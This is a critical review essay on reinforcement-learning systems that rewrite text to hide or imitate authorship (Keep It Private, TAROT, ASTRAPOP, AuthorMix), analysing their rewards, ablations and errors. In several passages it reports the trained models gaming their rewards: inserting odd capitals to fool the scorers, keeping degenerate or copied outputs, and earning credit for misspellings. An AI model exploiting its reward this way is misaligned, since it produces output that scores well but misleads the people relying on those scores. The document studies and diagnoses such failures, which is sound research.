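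This tendency matters because Bao and Carpuat tested only pairs by the same author. A program that always answers "same author" would score 100 on such a test, even if it couldn't tell authors apart. Their verifier was trained on Reddit profiles and may not share this tendency, but a test without different-author pairs can't show whether it does. For the same reason, a score of 42.3 doesn't show that the verifier is worse than chance. Comparing systems is more informative than any single score.

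The amount of text also makes a large difference. When Bao and Carpuat increased the profile from 1 to 16 comments, LUAR's top-8 hit rate rose only from 0% to 4% for KiP-BART-Para's rewrites, compared with 2% to 93% for unmodified comments. The character-based verifier did much better with more text. At two and four comments, the rewrites fooled it more often than the originals did, but by eight comments they no longer did. This is hard to reconcile with the 46.6 in the table, since that test's description implies profiles of 16 comments. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

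Results on blogs were similar. The test used two excerpts, averaging 211 words, from each of 200 bloggers, and the models had no further training on blogs. LUAR's hit rate fell from 51% to 4% for KiP-BART-Para and 1% for KiP-DIPPER, but the verifier's score barely fell, from 89.4 to 87.6 and 86.1. The rewrites preserved less meaning than on Reddit, with SBERT similarities of 69.9 and 64.9. One likely reason the verifier's score stayed high is that four-character sequences capture names and subject words as well as style. Bloggers who regularly write about the same people and places repeat those words, and a faithful rewrite has to keep many of them.

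KiP did less well in a more recent test. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes another method and compares it with KiP on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. With 16 posts per profile, LUAR had a mean reciprocal rank of 92.7 out of 100 on KiP's Reddit rewrites. This score is the average of one divided by the right author's rank, scaled so that 100 means the right author always came first. On blogs, the right author was in the top eight 94% of the time.

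Ma and colleagues used a different attack, though, which matched one set of a person's rewritten posts with another rewritten set. An attacker could therefore use anything KiP left in both sets, including subject matter, and had only 250 candidates to choose from. The Reddit posts in this test were also longer and all concerned financial hardship. The result applies to someone who runs KiP on everything they publish under two names, while Bao and Carpuat assumed the attacker had unmodified writing to compare against.

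Ma and colleagues came closer to that assumption in a test with 500 journalists, where they matched rewritten tweets with unmodified news articles and rewritten articles with unmodified tweets. A different authorship model placed the right journalist in its top eight 8% to 15% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Ma and colleagues don't report the rate for unmodified text in the same comparison, so we can tell that some trace of the author survives KiP, but not how much KiP removed.

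### Tangents, reversals and stray capitals

KiP-GPT2 has the highest SBERT similarity and acceptability of the four KiP models, but its rewrites are the least usable. They average 4.8 times the length of the original, or about 177 words for a 37-word comment. Bao and Carpuat found that the model tended to add long, fluent tangents on a related subject. In one sample, the original comment discusses what share of a person's statements are true. The rewrite copies the first sentence and then invents advice on how to defend the argument.

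The copied opening and shared subject keep the SBERT similarity high, and the tangent is grammatical and changes the style enough to lower LUAR's hit rate to 9%. But the copied words preserve many of the original's character sequences, so the verifier scores 72.8, slightly higher than on the unmodified comments. Without the verifier and the length measurement, KiP-GPT2 would look like a reasonable compromise.

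The length guardrail, which rejects anything more than 1.4 times as long as the original, did not prevent this. It only affects the reward during training, and nothing enforces it when the finished model rewrites a comment. The change in input length may also have contributed, since the training texts had at least 250 words and a model that had learned to write at that length may have kept going after a short comment. KiP-BART also slightly exceeded the limit, at 1.46 times the original length.

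Some of KiP-BART's samples have the opposite problem and hardly rewrite the comment. In one set of four, every output is the original comment in lowercase, apart from a missing full stop. Such edits still lower LUAR's hit rate, as the normalizer showed.

The two best-scoring systems make real changes, and the samples show several kinds of error:

- KiP-BART-Para turned "you can't be so literal" into "can be literal", which reverses the meaning. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings often barely registers a lost negation.
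- In the same comment, the low enthusiasm of a politician's supporters became "low expectations".
- Both systems changed a statement that 25% of someone's comments were "half true" to say that 25% were false.
- Both inserted capitals in odd places. KiP-DIPPER wrote "haLF" and "Are true", and KiP-BART-Para wrote that an app tracks "Movement when The app Open".

The capitals look like a trick the models learned from the reward. All the training originals were in lowercase, so a capital letter mid-sentence was an easy way to make a rewrite look like someone else's. It would barely lower the similarity score if the meaning model was not very sensitive to capitals. KiP kept the discriminator that Laban and colleagues designed to catch such tricks, but gave it a weight of 1, compared with 3 for the LUAR distance.

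Ma and colleagues saw similar damage on other data. KiP stayed close to the original wording and kept many details, but it sometimes broke words into fragments, which lowered its acceptability scores.

### Removing parts of the reward

To find out what each part of the reward contributes, Bao and Carpuat retrained KiP-BART-Para with one part missing at a time.

| Version | LUAR distance | SBERT similarity | Acceptability |
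|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.426 | 0.771 | 0.615 |
| No guardrails | 0.632 | 0.378 | 0.383 |
| No fluency reward | 0.246 | 0.818 | 0.608 |
| No meaning reward | 0.265 | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| No privacy reward | 0.384 | 0.812 | 0.591 |

Removing the guardrails, two simple rules about length and repetition, had by far the largest effect. The LUAR distance rose by almost half, which made this model look like the best one on the authorship score alone, but SBERT similarity halved and acceptability fell by more than a third. The rewards for meaning, fluency and acceptability were still in place, but they weren't enough to prevent these drops without the guardrails.

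The paper gives no samples from this version and removes both guardrails at once, so it is unclear how the version failed. Repetition is a plausible guess. BLOOM-7b, a general language model that the researchers prompted to paraphrase but did not train on the reward, often repeated itself and produced texts 26 times as long as the originals. In the main Reddit test, it had the largest LUAR distance (0.469) and the lowest SBERT similarity (0.443).

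The unguarded model's two embedding terms add up to about −3.32 on average, compared with −3.08 for the full model, and its acceptability is lower too, so these averages give no sign that it found a way to earn a higher reward. A language model assigns high probability to repeated phrases, so the unguarded model may have made up the difference on fluency, which the ablation doesn't report. The averages may also hide a mixture of very good and very bad scores. Another possibility is that training went wrong and the model couldn't recover, since comparing samples with one another gives little help once nearly all of them are bad. The ablation shows that the guardrails were essential, but not which of these problems they prevented.

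The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing the meaning reward lowers the LUAR distance from 0.426 to 0.265, which is below the distance without the privacy reward. The distance should rise instead, because the model is freer to move away from the author's style. Swapping the labels of the two rows wouldn't resolve the problem, because removing the meaning reward would then raise the SBERT similarity.

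Bao and Carpuat write that removing the LUAR reward improves privacy at the expense of meaning, but their table shows the reverse, which is also what one would expect. They also refer to row 7 of a table that has only five rows. They conclude that the meaning, soundness and privacy rewards are all necessary, but removing the fluency reward left acceptability almost unchanged, and removing the meaning reward raised it. Some of these differences may be noise, because they report one result per version and don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

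BART-Para has a LUAR distance of 0.338 before training, 0.384 after training without the privacy reward, and 0.426 after training with it. If these figures are reliable, the privacy reward accounts for less than half of the distance that training added, and most of KiP-BART-Para's total distance comes from ordinary paraphrasing.

### What human readers thought

Bao and Carpuat asked people to judge 396 rewrites of Reddit comments, 99 from each of four systems: KiP-DIPPER, KiP-BART-Para, round-trip translation, and Stylo, a rule-based program that adjusts features such as sentence length and word choice. Annotators scored each rewrite 0 if it was not a paraphrase of the original, 1 if it was an ungrammatical paraphrase, and 2 if it was a grammatical one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the score. The main text reports 36 participants and the appendix 27. It is unclear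 from the total of 1,188 judgements which is right, since both numbers divide it evenly.

Annotators judged KiP-DIPPER's paraphrases the most grammatical of the four. This result is meaningful because they could not see the scores that the model was trained to maximize. They preferred KiP-DIPPER even though round-trip translation scored higher on both SBERT similarity (89.0 versus 70.1) and acceptability (85.5 versus 63.3).

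Some of that preference may be because the other methods were weak. Round-trip translation turned "a deceptive way" of looking at something into "a seductive way", and Stylo replaced the verb in "all that sustains her" with part of a dictionary definition. The study left out DIPPER, the model that training started from, so it can't show whether training on the reward made the rewrites better or worse. The instructions also allowed for minor mistakes that might have come from the original's grammar.

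The five published samples from KiP-DIPPER vary in quality. One is a good, shorter version of a comment about app permissions, and another changes only "He's" to "He is". The rewrite of a comment about half-true statements has a factual error, stray dashes and the odd capitals in "haLF", and would be hard to rate as a 2. Five samples are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. But nobody asked the annotators whether a rewrite read like something a person would post, so they could give a 2 to one that would look odd in a forum.

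## TAROT: a reward made of two embedding scores alone

TAROT, which Loiseau and colleagues released in July 2024, has a much simpler reward than Keep It Private:

reward = GTE similarity + (1 − LUAR similarity)

Both similarities compare a rewrite with its own original. The reward has no terms for fluency, grammar, length or repetition. An exact copy earns 1, so a rewrite beats a copy only if it gains more in authorship distance than it loses in meaning. Hugging Face's *TAROT-DPO* page lists the two scorers as gte-large-en-v1.5 and LUAR-MUD, the version of LUAR trained on Reddit comments. Bao and Carpuat's paper, which used policy optimisation to hide authorship, came out a month before the one by Loiseau and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do this.

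TAROT continues training the *Keep it Simple* model on Yelp reviews, without using the reviewers' names. It starts from a simplification model because simpler text carries less information, including about its author. In preliminary experiments, this model gave better privacy and usefulness than models of similar size that copy, paraphrase, back-translate or summarize. It already rewrites text and hides authors to some extent, so the effect of the new reward is the difference between the trained models and the original model.

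### Keeping text useful for a task

Loiseau and colleagues define success with two classifiers. One, the attacker, predicts who wrote the text. The other performs a task on the text, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A rewrite succeeds if the attacker predicts the wrong author and the task classifier still gives the right label.

This suits an organization that holds personal texts and wants to analyse them. Loiseau and colleagues cite the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires anyone who collects personal data to state its purpose. They agree that someone publishing a text needs to keep its exact message, but argue that for data analysis "some degree of content alteration may be acceptable" if it improves privacy.

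Loiseau and colleagues left the downstream task out of the reward so that one model would serve many tasks and would not learn to write text that fits a particular label. GTE similarity therefore has to stand in for every task, but it is an imperfect substitute because a task may depend on a small part of the meaning. A rewritten review that describes the same film but omits the verdict could still have high GTE similarity to the original, although it would be useless for sorting reviews by sentiment.

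### What PPO and DPO each optimise

TAROT comes in two versions. TAROT-PPO samples rewrites from the current model, scores them with the sum above and subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.2. TAROT-DPO needs pairs of rewrites, which a program prepares in advance:

1. The starting model writes two versions of a review.
2. GTE and LUAR score both versions.
3. The program keeps the pair only if the authorship rewards differ by more than 0.10 and the meaning rewards differ by less than 0.05.
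4. It labels the version with the higher authorship reward as preferred.

The meaning reward never decides which version wins. Suppose version A has a meaning reward of 0.80 and an authorship reward of 0.20, while version B has 0.84 and 0.05. A wins because of its higher authorship reward, although B is closer to the original in meaning. If B's meaning reward were 0.95, the gap between the two meaning rewards would be too wide and the program would discard the pair. The training data therefore has no pairs in which a rewrite loses because it changed the original's meaning more.

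In every pair the filter keeps, the version labeled as preferred has a summed reward at least 0.05 higher than the other's. But the filter removes all the pairs that could teach the model to give up some privacy to preserve meaning. Loiseau and colleagues added the filter because they found that training converged faster without pairs whose authorship rewards were close.

The DPO loss for one pair is

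loss = −log σ( β × (change for preferred − change for rejected) )

Each "change" is the log-probability of that version under the current model minus its log-probability under the starting model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With TAROT's β of 0.1, σ reaches 0.9 only when the difference between the changes reaches 22, which means the preferred version has become 3.5 billion times more likely relative to the rejected one. Over 100 tokens, a relative gain of 25% per token is enough to achieve this. This β still lets the model move far from its starting point.

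The pairs also all come from the starting model, and the new text the model writes during DPO training is never scored. If the rewrites begin to lose meaning, they earn a lower reward under PPO, but DPO keeps training on the same pairs.

### Results beside the untuned model

Loiseau and colleagues tested both versions on IMDb film reviews, blog posts, and short academic texts written for a study of authorship. The other classifier predicted a review's sentiment, a blog post's topic (out of 13), or which of two background categories the writer of an academic text belonged to. For each source, they ran one test with 10 authors and one with 20. The attacker was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that they trained on original texts by the same authors.

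The table gives accuracy in percent. "Base" is the simplification model before training on TAROT's reward. Lower attribution accuracy and higher task accuracy are better.

| Test | Attribution, original | Base | PPO | DPO | Task, original | Base | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 10 authors | 99.8 | 62.5 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| IMDb, 20 authors | 99.8 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 17.3 | 79.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
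| Blogs, 10 authors | 61.1 | 32.4 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 46.7 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 24.6 |
| Blogs, 20 authors | 61.1 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| Academic, 10 authors | 70.4 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 22.2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Academic, 20 authors | 42.9 | 21.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 86.1 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 64.2 |

On IMDb with 10 authors, the base model cuts attribution from 99.8% to 62.5%. PPO training raises it to 88.9%, which undoes most of the protection. Across all six tests, PPO gives lower attribution than the base model in three and higher in three. On this evidence, training directly on the summed reward gave no consistent gain in privacy.

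DPO lowers attribution in all six tests. The reward did not use DeBERTa, so this is good evidence that the DPO model removes more than the features LUAR measures. But its task accuracy is lower than the base model's in five of the six tests. On blogs by 10 authors, the topic classifier is right 24.6% of the time, compared with 46.7% on the originals. On IMDb with 10 authors, sentiment accuracy is 57.1%, while guessing would give about 50%.

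Some of the privacy DPO provides probably comes from shortening the text, which Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge their models do, especially with long texts. The IMDb reviews average nearly 400 tokens, while the sample code on the Hugging Face page limits the output to 128.

PPO's result on IMDb is harder to explain. Its rewrites share fewer words with the originals than the base model's do, so the cause isn't simply more copying. PPO may be keeping details that help identify the author. In a published sample, the original review ends with "5 stars", which the base model drops and the PPO model keeps. Keeping it would help an attacker if the reviewer always ends reviews that way.

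Chance may also have affected these scores. Before rounding, the base and PPO sentiment scores on IMDb with 20 authors are 39.47% and 47.37%, which match 15 and 18 correct answers out of 38. If the test used only 38 reviews, differences of ten points mean little, and the small sample would also help explain how a two-class classifier scored below 50%.

### Attackers that train on rewritten text

An attacker trained only on original texts may fail on a rewrite because the rewrite looks unfamiliar, even if it still contains traces of the author. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker that runs known writing by each candidate through the same obfuscation program that produced the rewrite, then trains on the output.

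The experiment used 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, 80 for training and 20 for testing. The attacker was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it used features such as letter frequencies and function words. Both obfuscators make local edits. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by rule, and Mutant-X searches for word replacements that lower an attacker's confidence. The table shows how often the attacker identified the right blogger, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

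| Attacker's training text | Tested on originals (%) | Tested on DS-PAN (%) | Tested on Mutant-X (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All three | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Mutant-X cuts attribution from 76.7% to 44.3%, but an attacker who trains on its output gets back to 75.7%. Almost all of the apparent protection came from the attacker's unfamiliarity with the edited text. DS-PAN, which makes more changes and preserves less of the text, does slightly better, limiting an attacker trained on its output to 68.6%.

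An attacker who trains on the output of both programs recovers most of the accuracy without knowing which one the writer used. Training on only the wrong program's output helps less. An attacker trained on Mutant-X output scores 48.5% on DS-PAN text, slightly below the 50.7% of one trained on original text, although Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on obfuscated text always tends to help.

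Loiseau and colleagues ran two attacks of this kind against TAROT, one trained on rewrites alone and one trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. On IMDb with 10 authors, both attacks regained accuracy against methods that edit individual words. The rewrites-only attack did not help against any system that regenerates the whole text, including TAROT and the base model, but the mixed attack regained some accuracy against TAROT-DPO and GPT-3.5. Loiseau and colleagues describe TAROT as the first obfuscation method shown to resist such attackers.

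A rewrite may show this kind of resistance because it removed the author's habits and kept the rest, or because it discarded so much that no attacker could recover anything. Telling these apart requires checking what else the text has lost. Retrained attackers have since become a more common test. For example, *I Am No One* (2026) reports that a paraphrasing system lowered such an attacker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77 to 35 on the ILLINOIS9 dataset.

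### Adding up the ablation scores

Loiseau and colleagues trained some models with one part of the reward missing. For these models, they report the average GTE and LUAR similarities of the rewrites, but not the total reward. The last column below, which is not in their paper, shows the result of applying the training formula to those averages.

| Model | GTE similarity | LUAR similarity | GTE + (1 − LUAR) |
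|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, meaning reward only | 0.993 | 0.975 | 1.018 |
| PPO, authorship reward only | 0.421 | 0.403 | 1.018 |
| PPO, full reward | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.894 |
| DPO, meaning reward only | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| DPO, authorship reward only | 0.633 | 0.706 | 0.927 |
| DPO, full reward | 0.738 | 0.915 | 0.823 |

The full PPO model was trained to maximize the sum of the two scores, but its average sum of 0.894 is the lowest of the three PPO models. The meaning-only model, which mostly copies, and the authorship-only model, which writes just a few words, both average 1.018. Copying every review exactly would score 1, which is also higher than the full model's average.

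The full model is more useful than the other two because it *didn't* find the highest-scoring outputs. Several things could have held it back.

One is its starting point. The base model writes simplified versions of a text, so most early samples are simplified. A small change to one of them may not raise the reward, even if copying the original text in full would.

The KL penalty also discourages the model from moving far from the base model. If the base model copied one review in a hundred, a model that always copied would have a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. With β = 0.2, the penalty would be 0.92, while copying would raise the reward by about 0.11. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on meaning alone did learn to copy, presumably under the same penalty.

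Another reason is that the two rewards work against each other. Compared with the full model's rewrites, near-copies gain 0.168 in the meaning reward but lose 0.044 in the authorship reward. Texts of a few words gain 0.528 in the authorship reward but lose 0.404 in the meaning reward. Both have a net gain of 0.124. The full model would therefore gain less from either extreme than a model trained only on the reward which that extreme raises, and the two extremes lie in opposite directions.

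Training was also fairly short, at three passes over the data, which took 15 to 20 hours on a single graphics card. A longer run, a weaker penalty or a better search might have pushed the full model towards one of the extremes. Loiseau and colleagues did not test this, so the ablation shows where the high rewards are but doesn't show what further training would have done.

The averages can be added here because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which isn't true of Keep It Private's logarithms. But an average can hide differences between rewrites, so some from the full model may well score above 1. There is only one value for each model, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The exact tie at 1.018 is a coincidence. PPO maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, and the table leaves out the penalty, so the full model may have done best on its actual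 objective.

Much of the problem comes from the different scales of the two scores. Even the full models' outputs have LUAR similarities of 0.931 and 0.915 to the originals, so the authorship reward contributes less than 0.09. GTE similarity drops much further when a model rewrites. Compared with an exact copy, the full DPO model gains 0.085 in authorship distance and loses 0.262 in GTE similarity. Texts of only a few words also get an average GTE similarity of 0.421. If they got zero, the sum of their two scores would be about 0.6, well below the full model's.

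Multiplying the scores would remove the incentive to copy, but it would give very short texts an even bigger lead. The geometric means of the PPO models' two average rewards are about 0.16 for the copying model, 0.24 for the full model and 0.50 for the model that writes a few words. Keep It Private's weighted logarithms rank the three models in the same order. A rule against short outputs, like Keep It Private's length guardrail, would address this problem directly.

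### Fluent reviews of a different film

On IMDb with 10 authors, TAROT-DPO's rewrites score higher for acceptability than the original human-written reviews. The CoLA classifier scores are 69.3 for the originals, 66.7 for the base model's rewrites, 74.5 for PPO's and 81.1 for DPO's. Measures of overlap with the original fall after training. BERTScore drops from 85.6 for the base model to 84.5 for PPO and 80.6 for DPO, and BLEU drops from 24.1 to 20.8 for PPO and 10.8 for DPO.

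The published samples show how both can happen. One reviewer loved a film's story although it was "a tad corny at times", and thought the acting and the content kept it going. DPO's version drops the criticism and the acting, adds that the story is "full of action, personality and humour", and uses the phrase "keeps me going" twice in one sentence. Each sentence is grammatical, so little in the rewrite would lower its score from the acceptability classifier. The classifier doesn't compare the rewrite with the original, and repetition isn't a grammatical error.

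A longer sample is worse. The original praises a comedy in which Walter Matthau plays an old man who tells outrageous lies in Central Park and drives another man nuts. DPO's version:

- describes Matthau himself as living in the park
- reverses the relationship, so that the other man drives *him* nuts
- leaves out the verdict, "Wonderful movie - 5 stars"

Without the verdict, a sentiment classifier has almost nothing to base its label on, even though the rewrite is still about Matthau, Central Park and tall stories. This is the weakness of using overall similarity as a substitute for task performance. A single sample can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with a sentiment accuracy of 57.1%.

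Rewrites of academic texts can contain invented content too. One original explains how its writer programmed a simulation of living organisms in C++, but in DPO's version the organisms seem to be real and have "even been observed to think about their environment". Another sample, about gothic fiction, repeats "new and old, new and old".

The base model already invented details before training with TAROT's reward. Its version of the Matthau review adds a bar where he is a regular and a feud with his friends. The reward does little to discourage such inventions. An extra sentence about the same subject may lower GTE similarity only slightly, and if it isn't in the reviewer's style, it can raise the authorship reward.

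Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that DPO introduces new themes and repetition that can distract from the original meaning, and they warn that their models may produce plausible but false text. They argue that such changes may not matter because the rewrites are meant for training and running classifiers.

A new sentiment classifier trained on rewritten IMDb reviews was more accurate than the original classifier was on the original reviews, and rewrites from the two TAROT versions gave the highest accuracy. A rewrite can't contain information about a reviewer's opinion that wasn't in the original, so the gain must come from making the opinion easier to learn or from chance. Either way, the result suggests that the rewritten reviews as a group still conveyed the reviewers' opinions.

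The defence fails for blogs, where accuracy stayed below the original level even after retraining. Loiseau and colleagues attribute this to the posts being short, so that any change affects a large part of the content. One post reads, "Is anyone else gonna actually blog?" The DPO model rewrites it as a question about a "list of potential bloggers" and what they write about. Neither this rewrite nor the Matthau review would be acceptable to someone who wants to post under a pseudonym, which was the purpose of Keep It Private.

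### From embedding scores to task scores

In *TAU-EVAL*, the same five researchers (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether general measures of similarity predict how useful a rewrite is for a task. Their software framework trains a classifier on original texts, runs it on rewritten ones and records the drop in accuracy. They applied it to StyleRemix, an earlier obfuscation system, and to several general-purpose language models prompted to rewrite text, but not to TAROT.

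For each task, they used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of the rewriting systems by accuracy with the ranking by each general measure. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sentence-BERT similarity averaged 0.468 over eight datasets, so it put about 73% of pairs in the same order as accuracy did. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, did better, averaging 0.578. The acceptability score averaged 0.417.

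Sentence-BERT similarity had its lowest tau, 0.096, on IMDb sentiment. This is weak evidence against TAROT's approach, because nearly all the systems kept sentiment accuracy between 92% and 96%, which left little difference to predict. Fake news detection is a more informative test because accuracy ranged from 48% to 98%. There, Sentence-BERT similarity had a tau of only 0.248, compared with 0.774 for ROUGE. A likely reason is that fake news is partly recognizable by its style, which a good meaning score is supposed to ignore. In such a task, hiding the author directly conflicts with keeping the text useful.

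Tau-Eval allows a rough comparison of TAROT with newer models because it tests attribution on the same 10 IMDb authors, though with a different attacker. Small and medium-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, given only a short prompt and no training for the task, reduced attribution to between 19% and 40%, a range that includes TAROT-DPO's 34.7%. The same models kept sentiment accuracy above 91% on another set of film reviews, but the classifier there was also much better on unedited text than TAROT's was.

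In their next project, *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) search for a better prompt instead of training the rewriting model. A language model rewrites some texts, receives feedback on the scores and proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps the instructions that give the best combinations of privacy and usefulness. Each search uses 111 training examples, 111 validation examples and up to 1,500 runs of the model. They argue that no single strategy suits every kind of text, and Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of "one-size-fits-all obfuscation" in *STAMP*.

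Most of the scores now measure the task itself:

| Texts | Privacy score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Whether a language model can name the person | Accuracy in identifying the occupation |
| Synthetic Reddit posts | Whether a language model can infer a personal attribute | ROUGE-1 (shared words) |
| Court cases | Share of sensitive phrases removed | Similarity from a model that reads both texts together |
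| Chatbot prompts | Share of personal details removed | A language model's judgement of the resulting answers |
| Medical exam cases | LUAR distance | Accuracy in choosing the correct answer |

The medical task still uses LUAR distance, but it now measures usefulness by whether a language model can still answer the exam question. With unedited cases, the model gets 64.0% right. The best prompt for Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, gives a LUAR distance of 0.246 and lowers accuracy to 45.9%. A method that adds random noise to the model's word choices more than doubles the LUAR distance, to 0.516, but accuracy falls to 9.8%. As in TAROT's ablation, badly damaged text can get an excellent authorship score, but here the usefulness score makes the damage obvious.

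A small human study also separates usefulness from faithfulness, a distinction that TAROT's defence relies on. Seven people from the researchers' organization judged rewrites of 100 biographies and chatbot prompts without knowing which system had written them. For the optimized Qwen3 prompts, they judged that the text would still serve its task 85% of the time, but that it preserved the original's main meaning only 63% of the time.

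## Imitating a chosen author: ASTRAPOP and AuthorMix

Keep It Private and TAROT reward a rewrite for moving away from its author's style, whatever style results. Other systems also aim for the style of a particular author. People may want this for reasons other than privacy, such as having a chatbot that writes the way they do. Imitation can also hide an author, because an attribution program that compares candidates may pick the imitated author instead. The obvious danger is impersonation. Liu and colleagues, who built the early system ASTRAPOP, suggest that people who want privacy imitate a mixture of authors or the typical style of a community.

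Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, set out the version of the task these systems work on. The program has to rewrite one Reddit user's posts in the style of another user, using only 16 posts, or about 500 tokens, to learn that style.

### Moving away and moving toward

Patel and colleagues track a rewrite through an authorship-embedding space with two scores. Written in terms of the angles between embeddings, they are

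toward = (source-to-target angle − rewrite-to-target angle) ÷ source-to-target angle

away = source-to-rewrite angle ÷ source-to-target angle

A negative toward score counts as 0, and an away score above 1 counts as 1. Suppose the source and target authors are 60° apart, and the rewrite is 45° from the source and 50° from the target. The away score is 45/60 = 0.75, but the toward score is only (60 − 50)/60 = 0.17. If the rewrite had moved 45° straight towards the target, it would be 15° away from it and both scores would be 0.75. The rewrite in this example instead moved mostly sideways, and the systems below get similar scores.

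A rewrite can easily have a high away score and a low toward score. Thillainathan and colleagues asked a language model to paraphrase passages from novels in a neutral, encyclopedic tone. The paraphrases scored 0.91 on away and 0.01 on toward. Their system, AuthorMix, scored only 0.67 on away. By this measure, someone who only wants to hide their authorship would do better with the neutral paraphrase, which kept nearly as much of the meaning.

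A rewriter can also raise its toward score by copying the target author's examples. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) reports that one simple prompt did this on Reddit posts. The prompt's toward score, on that paper's scale, was 0.849, compared with 0.636 for STYLL, Patel and colleagues' more elaborate prompting method. But its entailment score was only 0.205, and its overlap with the target's examples, counted in pairs of neighboring words, was 0.571, compared with 0.034 for STYLL. Copying raises the toward score even more because authorship embeddings respond to content as well as style.

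### ASTRAPOP: rewards for style alone

Liu and colleagues released ASTRAPOP in March 2024, shortly before Keep It Private came out. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, in two stages. GPT-3.5 first paraphrased Reddit posts into neutral English, and the model learned to turn each paraphrase back into the original post, with a few examples of the author's writing as a guide. Policy optimisation followed. The program now gave the model examples from a different author, so there was no original to recover, and scored the output with

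reward = T + A − length penalty

T is the LUAR cosine similarity between the rewrite and the target author's writing, and A is one minus the similarity between the rewrite and the source author's writing. In the example above, T is cos 50° = 0.64 and A is 1 − cos 45° = 0.29, for a total of 0.94. An exact copy of the source would score 0.50.

Liu and colleagues left meaning out of this reward for efficiency and stability, and relied on the paraphrasing set-up and a KL penalty to preserve it. In the finished system, one model paraphrases the text into neutral English and another restyles the paraphrase. The restyling model doesn't receive the original, so it can't restore anything the paraphrase lost. The paraphrases had an average SBERT similarity of 0.764 to the original posts, and the final rewrites had about 0.73, so most of the loss happened before the restyling.

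The length penalty, which Liu and colleagues adapted from *Beyond BLEU*, discourages the empty or very short texts that some early models wrote. A rewrite that is half or twice as long as its input loses 0.28, and an empty one loses 0.65. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a blunter rule for stories in the style of famous novelists: a story below a minimum length gets zero reward for completeness.

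The table gives results for 100 source and 100 target authors. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is related to DPO but doesn't need the starting model for comparison. The combined style score is the geometric mean of the toward and away scores, and the joint score is the geometric mean of the combined style score and SBERT similarity.

| Model | Toward | Away | SBERT | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
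| STYLL | 0.159 | 0.845 | 0.529 | 0.440 |
| ASTRAPOP before policy optimisation | 0.137 | 0.707 | 0.754 | 0.484 |
| ASTRAPOP-PPO | 0.147 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| ASTRAPOP-DPO | 0.164 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.507 |
| ASTRAPOP-CPO | 0.165 | 0.752 | 0.726 | 0.505 |

All three algorithms improved both style scores and lost a little meaning, and DPO and CPO did slightly better than PPO. The gains are small, considering that LUAR was used for both the reward and the evaluation. Even the best model covered about a sixth of the distance to the target author. Removing T or A lowered the joint score under every algorithm, except that CPO and DPO scored nearly the same when only A was removed.

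Liu and colleagues got much larger gains on another task, rewriting English essays to seem like the work of a writer with a different native language. LUAR was poor at recognizing native languages, so a classifier trained for the purpose supplied the reward. CPO raised the toward score from 0.286 to 0.655, while SBERT similarity fell from 0.917 to 0.897. But human judges picked the target style for 54% of the rewrites after CPO and 52% before it, which is not a significant difference. Their rating of how much content survived fell from 1.27 to 1.02 out of 2.

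A published sample suggests that the classifier was rewarding misspellings. The target writer misspells many words, and the rewrite begins, "because the advertisment have alot effec on the custumers". Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the errors belong to the target's style, but the sample also shows that a faithful imitation can be hard to read.

### Entailment instead of cosine similarity

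AuthorMix adds a direct test of meaning to the reward:

reward = √(toward × entailment score)

The toward score comes from STAR, an authorship model trained on 4.5 million texts by 70,000 authors. Thillainathan and colleagues worked with classic fiction, where STAR distinguished novelists better than LUAR did. An exact copy of the source gets zero reward because it is no closer to the target than the source was.

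The entailment score is the Mutual Implication Score (MIS). One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She left in tears" entails "She left", but not the reverse. MIS uses a model trained to recognize entailment and checks both directions, giving a score between 0 and 1. Both directions matter because the original doesn't follow from a rewrite that leaves something out, and a rewrite that invents something doesn't follow from the original. Losing a negation often barely changes cosine similarity, but it should break entailment in both directions.

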